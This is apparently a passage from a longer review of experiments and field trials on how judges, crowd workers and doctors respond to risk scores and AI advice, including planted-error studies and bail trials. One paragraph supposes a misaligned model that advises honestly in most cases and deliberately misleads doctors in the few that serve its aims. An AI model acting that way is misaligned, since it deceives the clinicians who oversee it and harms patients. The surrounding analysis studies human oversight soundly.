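Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured influence and accuracy in the same experiment. They trained a model on the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, using age, type of offence and three facts about criminal history. The model predicted the chance that a defendant would be arrested again or miss court, about as accurately as tools that courts use. Then 554 crowd workers each estimated this chance for 25 defendants, in steps of 10 percentage points. Only one of the two groups saw the model's predictions.

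Workers earned more for better estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. If the defendant broke the terms, an estimate of 70% scored 0.91 and an estimate of 20% scored 0.36.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without the prediction | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Workers with the prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
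| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the model's prediction improved people's performance, but they still did worse than the model. Only 24% of the workers who saw the prediction beat the model over their 25 cases.

To measure influence, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average estimates for each defendant. If people without the prediction average 30%, the model gives 40% and people with the prediction average 36%, the influence is 0.6. This measure resembles the weight of advice, but people don't have to give a first answer, which they might cling to. The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the model more weight than their own judgement. The model was better than they were, so they would probably have earned more money by giving it even more weight. Among the 156 people who explained their approach, those who copied the prediction scored highest (0.81) and those who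 ignored it scored lowest (0.77).

These workers relied on the model too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also couldn't tell good predictions from bad ones, which should worry anyone who depends on human review. The model did much better on some workers' 25 defendants than on others', with average rewards from 0.69 to 0.91, yet workers' opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done. Workers who were more confident in their own predictions tended to perform worse. They did have a fair idea of how strongly the model had influenced them. So a reviewer might truthfully report relying heavily on a system without knowing whether it was wise to do so.

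The influence also varied with the defendant's race. When the model's prediction was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, the influence was about the same for both. Workers also raised the estimate above the model's for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates explained these increases, but race itself did not. The model's prediction already reflected much of that history, so the workers were in effect counting it twice.

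Machine advice seems to have had much less influence on predictions about defendants in another bail experiment, described in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. They group this result with Green and Chen's as evidence of a "modest effect".

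The label fits Green and Chen's 4% accuracy gain better than it fits an influence of 0.61. The two influence figures also measure different things. A count of changed predictions is low if people and the machine mostly agree to begin with. If they disagreed in 20% of cases, a change in 7% of all cases would mean that people switched to the machine's prediction in about a third of the disagreements. Counting changes also requires people to answer before they see the machine's prediction, which Green and Chen's method does not. And if the prediction is a yes or a no, someone who raises their estimate of the risk from 20% to 32% after seeing a score of 40% has an influence of 0.6 without changing their prediction.

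### Changing what the decision is about

A judge who sees a risk score may start to think more about risk in general. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, tested this on 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information.

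The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one, even after the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. They suggest that a judge thinking about blame may see poverty as a reason for mercy, while a judge thinking about future crime may see it as a sign of risk. The risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to future crime.

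If this is right, a study that reports only an average could miss the effect. Suppose risk information lowers the incarceration rate by 10 percentage points for affluent defendants and raises it by 10 points for poor ones. With equal numbers of each, the average change is zero, and judges would appear to have ignored the information. A measure of how closely people follow a score could also miss the effect, because the judge is reacting to the defendant's poverty.

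Similarly, in an experiment with hypothetical government loans, seeing a risk assessment made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid by 8.3%. Lending programmes usually aim to help people as well as to recover the money, so a better prediction of default could still lead to worse lending if it made officials overlook the first aim. A proposer could therefore also steer reviewers by giving them accurate information about one goal and leaving out the others.

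### How far the results carry

The strength of these experiments is that they randomly assign which number each person sees. If two groups read the same file and give different sentences, the number caused the difference. There is no agreed correct sentence for a case, but the dice experiment can show bias without one, because a dice roll should not affect a prison term.

Prediction tasks have right answers, but only for some defendants. Green and Chen could include only defendants whom courts had released, so their experiment provides little evidence about how reviewers handle those whom judges thought too dangerous to release. Mistaken approvals could be most serious in those cases.

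Most participants in the experiments with algorithms were crowd workers. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) objects that such people are not representative of experts and that they make predictions, whereas experts make decisions. The legal anchoring studies weaken the objection about representativeness, since professionals moved towards arbitrary numbers almost as much as lay people did, but they don't show that professionals would rely on an algorithm to the same extent. A judge with years of experience may have more confidence in their own view, whether or not it is justified. The objection about predictions is harder to answer, and Skeem and colleagues' results support it. An experiment that asks only for a prediction can't show whether a score changes how judges weigh one goal against another.

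The case files also contained little information. Green and Chen's workers saw the same five facts as the model, plus race and gender, so they had little to add and good reason to copy it. A real judge may know about a threat or a supportive employer that isn't in the database, and could then sensibly override the score. But more information can also make a judge's decisions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges work from a much noisier mix of police reports, victim statements and other material, some of it irrelevant. Experiments with such short files may exaggerate both how closely people should follow a score and how well they judge without one.

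These decisions had no effect on the defendants, and participants made them quickly. Half of Green and Chen's workers finished the tutorial, the surveys and all 25 predictions within 12 minutes, or less than half a minute per defendant. Imhoff and Nickolaus think people probably process a hypothetical case less thoroughly and so rely more on whatever number they have seen. Real stakes might make reviewers more careful, but the Kentucky judges, who were deciding real cases, had only a few minutes on the telephone.

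## Experiments with doctors given wrong AI advice

A biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show whether a patient had cancer when a mammogram was taken, so medical researchers can knowingly give doctors wrong advice and count how often the doctors reject it. Researchers can't do this with criminal sentencing, because nobody can prove what sentence a shoplifter deserves.

### Planting errors

Researchers can either write the wrong advice themselves or pick cases that a real AI got wrong. Both methods let them choose how often the advice is wrong, and they usually choose a rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) explain in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* that a nearly perfect AI would give people few chances to catch a mistake, and that people would probably ignore a very poor one. For their own study, they chose cases on which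 their AI was right 70% of the time, and 51 Hungarian high school students used it to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays.

The students' results depended heavily on the answer key. Scored against the labels in a public database, they did better with the AI (65.3%) than without it (60.4%). But the AI had learned from labels in the same database, so it may have picked up the database's mistakes, and a student who correctly disagreed with a mistaken label would have been marked wrong. Baltay and colleagues therefore had a radiologist and two trainees grade the X-rays again. This panel judged 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students were right 80.8% of the time with the AI and 78.4% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The panel members often disagreed with each other, so their answers may be no better than the database's.

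### Twelve wrong mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as an AI's but chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

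| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy. So a hospital that checked its radiologists' work only while its AI was performing well could not tell which of them would catch a mistake.

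The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of good advice, though it is often quoted as the harm alone. The radiologists never rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't separate the two effects. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have got only 30% right, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 10.

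### Missed cancers and false alarms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured what readers could do alone. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then six weeks later read the same 60 with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The AI's mistakes were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

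The AI missed 14 cancers. Readers found a median of 71% of these when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the readers' misses to this drop. It may explain some of them, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers found little more than half as many of these cancers with the AI, unless the lost fixations were mostly on the tumours. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

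By contrast, readers using the AI correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that software makers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms anyway.

These figures may also mean that readers simply became more reluctant to call women back, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone read the cases without the AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases a second time.

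Still, other evidence suggests that experienced doctors are good at dismissing false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 in 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 in 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated 19 in 30 as unremarkable both times. An expert can rule out a false alarm by examining the marked spot, whereas catching an aneurysm the AI missed means searching the whole image again.

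### Small shifts and reversed judgements

Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and measured small shifts in their estimates as well as reversals. They treated any systematic shift towards the AI's figure as anchoring. They used a cutoff of 25% for automation bias, because a common genetic test needs that share of tumour cells to work properly.

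Suppose the true share is 20%. A pathologist working alone estimates 18%. Later she sees an AI estimate of 40% and changes hers to 23%. She has moved nearly a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate but is still on the correct side of the cutoff, so this counts only as anchoring. If she changes it to 30% instead, Rosbach and colleagues count it as automation bias, because she has gone from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. These definitions depend only on her answers, so they can't show whether she stopped checking or examined the image carefully and still moved too far.

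Such reversals made up 38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's correct figure turned a wrong answer into a right one. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is a poor measure of the catch rate, even though it looks reassuring beside the mammogram results.

The average weight of advice was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that ignores the direction of a change, which probably makes the influence look larger than it was. A pathologist who estimated 30% alone, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then answered 20% would score 0.33, although she had moved away from the AI's estimate. Some estimates would also have changed between the two sessions even without AI advice. A regression that takes direction into account gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's estimate and 0.55 to the expert's own earlier estimate.

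The experts were partly able to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this gap is probably a statistical effect, because people whose first estimate was far off tend to do better on a second attempt anyway. But the weight of 0.30 means that they didn't manage to ignore the worse advice.

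For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. The weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. There were 19 reversals in each condition, but the experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. That comparison rests on few cases, and a countdown doesn't closely resemble a hospital's workload. Even under time pressure, the experts were more accurate on average with the AI than without it.

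### Trained doctors who could ignore the advice

In the experiments so far, doctors were always shown the AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which looking at it was optional. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half of the doctors were offered recommendations without errors, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

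Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed set contained errors in only half of the cases. If both groups did equally well on the other half, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

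Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether it helped, but it didn't fully protect them from bad advice. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, as in the mammogram experiment.

It is also unclear how much of this depends on the advice coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that radiologists giving a second opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when the mistaken first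 opinion came from an AI instead of a colleague. Doctors may sometimes trust an AI less than a colleague and still accept many of the AI's mistakes.

### More right answers, and mistakes that pass

As with the software that warns of prescribing mistakes, whether doctors gain from following an AI depends on how often it is wrong.

Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 80% of the cases that an AI would get right, and in 60% of the cases that it would get wrong, which tend to be harder. With the AI's advice, they are right in 95% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Their catch rate is therefore 30%. Out of 1,000 cases:

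| Cases where the AI is wrong | Correct diagnoses without AI | Correct diagnoses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 792 | 924 |
| 300 (the rate in the mammogram experiment) | 740 | 755 |
| 500 (the rate in the Pakistani trial) | 700 | 625 |

The doctors behave the same way in every row. When the AI is wrong in 40 cases, it adds 144 correct diagnoses and takes away 12. The gains and losses are equal when the AI is wrong in a third of cases, and when it is wrong in half, the doctors would do better without it.

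Now suppose the hospital tells its doctors to be more sceptical. They catch 50% of the wrong advice, but they also reject more good advice, so they are right in only 90% of the cases where the AI is right. The number of correct diagnoses falls from 924 to 884 if the AI is wrong in 40 cases, but rises from 755 to 780 if it is wrong in 300. Catching more of the wrong advice can therefore lead to more wrong diagnoses overall if the AI is usually right.

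These totals give every mistake equal weight. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary follow-up appointments to avoid one missed cancer. The sceptical doctors could then be the better choice even when the AI is rarely wrong.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI. Their accuracy was 91.7% with it and 83.2% without. The AI was wrong in 2.3% of the readings, and in 77.5% of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. But bad advice changed a pathologist's answer from right to wrong in only 12 of more than 5,000 readings.

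The pathologists were still wrong in 8.3% of readings with AI. The same figures imply that accepting the AI's errors accounts for about 1.8 of those percentage points, and that in nearly all the other cases the pathologists rejected a correct answer. They would have done better by always agreeing with the AI, as would Green and Chen's workers who predicted defendants' behaviour.

That pattern is common. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, not all of them medical. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the studies in that review, argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention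 to how people learn. A doctor may discover where a system fails after using it for a year, but not in a single afternoon.

There is still little evidence on doctors using language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool only two studies that scored diagnosis and management together. Doctors with AI did better by 4.88 percentage points on average, but in a new setting the researchers would expect anything from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. The result of any one trial could depend largely on how good the AI was and how many mistakes were deliberately added to its advice.

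The clinicians who gain most from AI may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that junior clinicians gain more from AI than senior ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment on reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points in both groups.

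### Do planted errors exaggerate the danger?

An experiment in which the AI is wrong 30% or 50% of the time exaggerates the total harm from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. It is harder to say whether these experiments also exaggerate the chance that a doctor will accept any particular mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to medical practice, partly because they did not come from tests of a real AI.

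Planted errors may do more harm than a real AI's errors, because researchers can put them in cases that doctors would otherwise get right. A real AI's errors tend to fall on difficult cases. In the lung study, the pathologists who agreed with a wrong answer had usually been wrong without the AI too. The British screening readers are an exception, since most of them could find most of the cancers their AI had missed when they didn't see its output. The overlap between human and machine mistakes seems to vary a lot between tasks, or between the sets of cases that researchers choose.

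The mix of cases in an experiment can also make sensible habits look bad. In the British experiment, 40 of the 60 mammograms contained cancer, and 14 of the AI's 20 negative results were wrong. Cancer is much rarer in real screening. An editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), assumes a rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an AI that missed one cancer in five and wrongly flagged a tenth of healthy women would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its negative results. A reader who had learned at work to trust negative results would do badly in the experiment, even if that trust was reasonable in real screening.

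Rare errors may be harder to catch. People searching images tend to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that accurate computer aids reduce this problem, while inaccurate ones lead to more missed cancers. Economic theory also predicts less checking when errors are rare, because a reviewer who expects the proposal to be right has less to gain from checking it. The lung pathologists' AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time, and they caught less than a quarter of its errors. Those cases were hard, so this doesn't prove that rarity made the pathologists careless, but it doesn't support the idea that reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

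Planted errors are also a better model of deliberate deception than of ordinary failure. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A misaligned model could give honest advice in thousands of cases and mislead doctors only in the few that mattered to its aims. Its error rate would be very low, and doctors who used it might be more accurate on average than doctors who didn't. Like the researchers, it could also choose cases that doctors would have got right alone, whereas an honest AI's accidental errors mostly fall on other cases.

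## Field trials and natural experiments in courts

Researchers can test how advice affects judges by withholding it in some cases and comparing the decisions. They can't give a judge false advice about a real defendant, as they gave doctors false readings of old mammograms. Two American trials, in Wisconsin and then in Utah, withheld a bail tool's advice in some cases, and a change in Kentucky law created a similar comparison by accident. The results seem to conflict. People often cite the Wisconsin trial as evidence that algorithms barely affect judges, while the Kentucky study found that a recommendation raised lenient decisions by up to half.

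### The Public Safety Assessment

Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges who decide on bail soon after an arrest. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. The PSA is a formula based on the arrested person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own laws and priorities, turns the scores into a recommendation.

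*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to come back to court, and cash bail. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

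*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in 1,891 cases. The researchers knew the PSA's recommendation even when the judge didn't, so they could count how often judges agreed with it without seeing it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
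| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge was more lenient than the PSA | 195 | 162 |
| Judge was harsher than the PSA | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it about three-quarters of the time, but most of that agreement would have occurred without seeing it. Seeing the PSA raised the agreement rate by 5.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 10.

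Seeing the PSA made judges somewhat more lenient when it recommended a signature bond and somewhat harsher when it recommended cash bail. The two shifts cancelled out, and judges granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so a count of lenient decisions would not have shown this influence.

The 5.6-point figure could be too low, because the same judges handled both groups of cases. A judge who saw the PSA in every other case might have started to weigh criminal history as the PSA does, even in cases without a printout.

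The trial eventually ran for two and a half years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports "modest" but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations in the final data. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA and 58% when the judge didn't. The prosecution and defence also saw the printout, so some of this effect may have come through the lawyers' arguments.

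### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made judges' decisions more accurate. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake in a single case, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens.

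Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and the same unknown number in each would commit a new crime on a signature bond. Without the PSA, the judge gives 75 people a signature bond and 20 of them commit a new crime. With the PSA, the judge again gives 75 people a signature bond, but only 18 of them commit one. The judge must then have set cash bail for two more people who would have offended and two fewer who wouldn't have. The judge therefore makes four fewer mistakes with the PSA, although we still don't know the total number of mistakes in either group.

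Of the 943 people whose judge didn't see the PSA, 211 received a signature bond and then committed a new crime, compared with 202 of the 948 whose judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Based on a rough calculation from the raw counts for new crimes, the margin of error on the change in total mistakes is about 7 percentage points either way. The PSA changed agreement by less than 6 percentage points. Even if all of those net changes had been mistakes, the trial might well have missed the harm, and it could equally have missed a benefit of the same size.

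The final report found that crime rates stayed the same, with new crimes following 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. This is even weaker evidence about the PSA's influence on judges. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but behave well under cash bail. If that is right, judges could have followed the PSA in every case without much effect on crime.

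Judges were probably also right to resist the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions did. They got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, an older language model, to decide from the same facts. Griffin and colleagues report that people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores.

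### Utah's paper files

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision online without a hearing, so they didn't hear from the defendant or any lawyer. They had the charges, the officer's account, whatever criminal records they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

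The judges were much harsher than the PSA. They agreed with it in about 42% of cases when they didn't see it and 48% when they did. Seeing the PSA had a clear effect, even though judges still disagreed with it more than half the time. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges made that decision about 20% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 28% of the time after seeing it. With this many cases, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

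Imai and colleagues find that the more harm we think cash bail does to defendants and the public, the stronger the case that the PSA improved decisions in Utah.

### Same predictions, new recommendations

In both trials, judges received a prediction and a recommendation together, so we can't tell which influenced them. Albright could separate the two effects in Kentucky because judges there could already hear the same risk levels before the June 2011 law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

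Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 in two ways. One was a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in decisions about high-risk defendants from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. The law raised this share by 15 percentage points, or about 50%.

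The other method, which economists call *difference-in-discontinuities*, compares only defendants near the cutoff. Someone with 13 points is almost the same risk as someone with 14, but a score of 13 is classed as moderate risk and leads to a recommendation of leniency, while 14 is classed as high risk and does not. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision than those just above it. Part of that gap could come from the word "moderate", or from prior felony convictions, which are more common just above the cutoff. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of people with 14 points who received lenient bail.

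Both estimates may also include the effect of the risk level itself, which the law required judges to consider and which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff, so the 50% figure is an upper limit.

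The recommendation also changed decisions in cases where judges could have learned almost nothing from the risk level. Defendants arrested for a misdemeanour, with no criminal history or other risk factors, were obviously low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its risk formula in March 2011. The law also made other changes, such as directing police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some offences. Albright excluded those offences.

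### Someone else to blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges might face. The public may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but if the judge was following an official recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever wrote it.

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misbehaving if released, and that the judge would then receive 10 units of blame. The expected blame for leniency is 2 units. The expected blame for setting money bail is 1.5 units, perhaps because someone may criticise the judge for jailing a person who can't pay. The judge therefore sets money bail. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for leniency, the expected blame falls to 1 unit and the judge chooses leniency, even though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

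Albright offers supporting anecdotes. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it is to ignore a high-risk warning: "you're just going to let them go?"

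These stories make cover a plausible explanation, but the Kentucky data can't confirm it. Albright tests it against one alternative, that a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction. The data are strong evidence against that alternative, since most judges already knew the risk level. Other explanations would also fit the data. Because the recommendation came from the state legislature, judges may have felt a duty to follow it or learned from it how much risk the public would accept. Busy judges may also have followed it to avoid having to give a reason, even a brief one, for departing from it.

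If judges follow recommendations mainly to protect themselves from blame, warning them about anchoring would do little good, because they are following the recommendations deliberately. A judge might also be blamed more for following a bad recommendation from a chatbot than one set by law, at least until other judges were following chatbots too.

Albright describes two other studies that point in the same direction. Hausman (2024) found that the US immigration authorities released half as many people after they removed release recommendations from their software, although they changed the software's predictions at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines, under which officials calculate a recommended sentence with a formula. When officials made arithmetic errors, sentences moved towards the mistaken recommendations. Of these court studies, this one comes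 closest to testing a planted error, and it suggests that wrong proposals can influence real sentences.

### When judges overrule the tool

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores influenced sentences, though less over time, and that judges often departed from the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status and employment helped to predict lighter sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than it recommended.

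Some of these departures may reflect a different aim rather than a mistake about risk. A judge can agree that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think his youth makes him less blameworthy. Departures that vary with the defendant's race are harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the judges were biased.

The fading influence is evidence against the worry that people grow more complacent the longer they use a machine. But it's unclear whether the judges had learned where the tool failed or had gone back to their old habits once the novelty wore off. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that judges who always followed the tool would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted.

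In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) asked which judges make good overrides. Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges who had received similar defendants. They then searched the case reports for facts the algorithm didn't use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address or aggravating circumstances.

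According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges seem to have identified what mattered. Only about six of the 62 judges in the study beat the algorithm, so these patterns could easily look different in another court.

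To judge its reviewers, a court would therefore need to know which facts they rely on when they override the AI's proposal, and whether those facts predict outcomes.

### How modest are the effects?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. They point to the frequent overrides, the tools' fading influence in Virginia and the Wisconsin trial, which found no change in error rates. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. In a court that incarcerated 40% of defendants, that would lower the rate to about 30%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

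Their review is right that judges don't simply obey the recommendations, since judges in all of these places rejected a large share of them. But the review omits Albright's study, which is some of the strongest evidence for a large effect. It also gives 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it, when that was the rate for judges who didn't see it.

The Wisconsin and Kentucky results are also closer than they look. We can ask of each recommendation how often judges would have gone against it anyway, and how much of that disagreement disappeared once they received it:

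| Recommendation | Followed without it | Followed with it | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: no money bail | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| Dane County: signature bond | 85% | 89% | 23% |
| Dane County: cash bail | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Utah: release without cash bail | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| Utah: cash bail or detention | 85% | 84% | None |

In Kentucky, judges would have gone against the recommendation in 69 of every 100 decisions, and the recommendation changed 15 of those 69. In Dane County, judges already granted a signature bond in 85% of the cases where the PSA recommended one, so there was little disagreement to remove. The recommendation removed about the same share of that disagreement as in Kentucky. The change was larger in Kentucky mainly because the legislature asked for something judges weren't already doing.

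The comparison is rough because the Kentucky figure is an upper limit and the Dane County change for signature bonds could be due to chance. Still, a recommendation that reverses between a tenth and a quarter of the decisions that would have gone against it has a moderate influence on any single case. Across a state, it can change what happens to thousands of people, even though judges keep the formal authority to reject it.

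The claim that judges don't rely on the tools too much is harder to support, because neither PSA trial could directly measure how often judges catch a tool's mistakes. A judge might reject 25% of a tool's recommendations and still accept most of the mistaken ones. The arithmetic errors in sentencing guidelines suggest that judges miss some mistakes.

### Why courts and laboratories disagree

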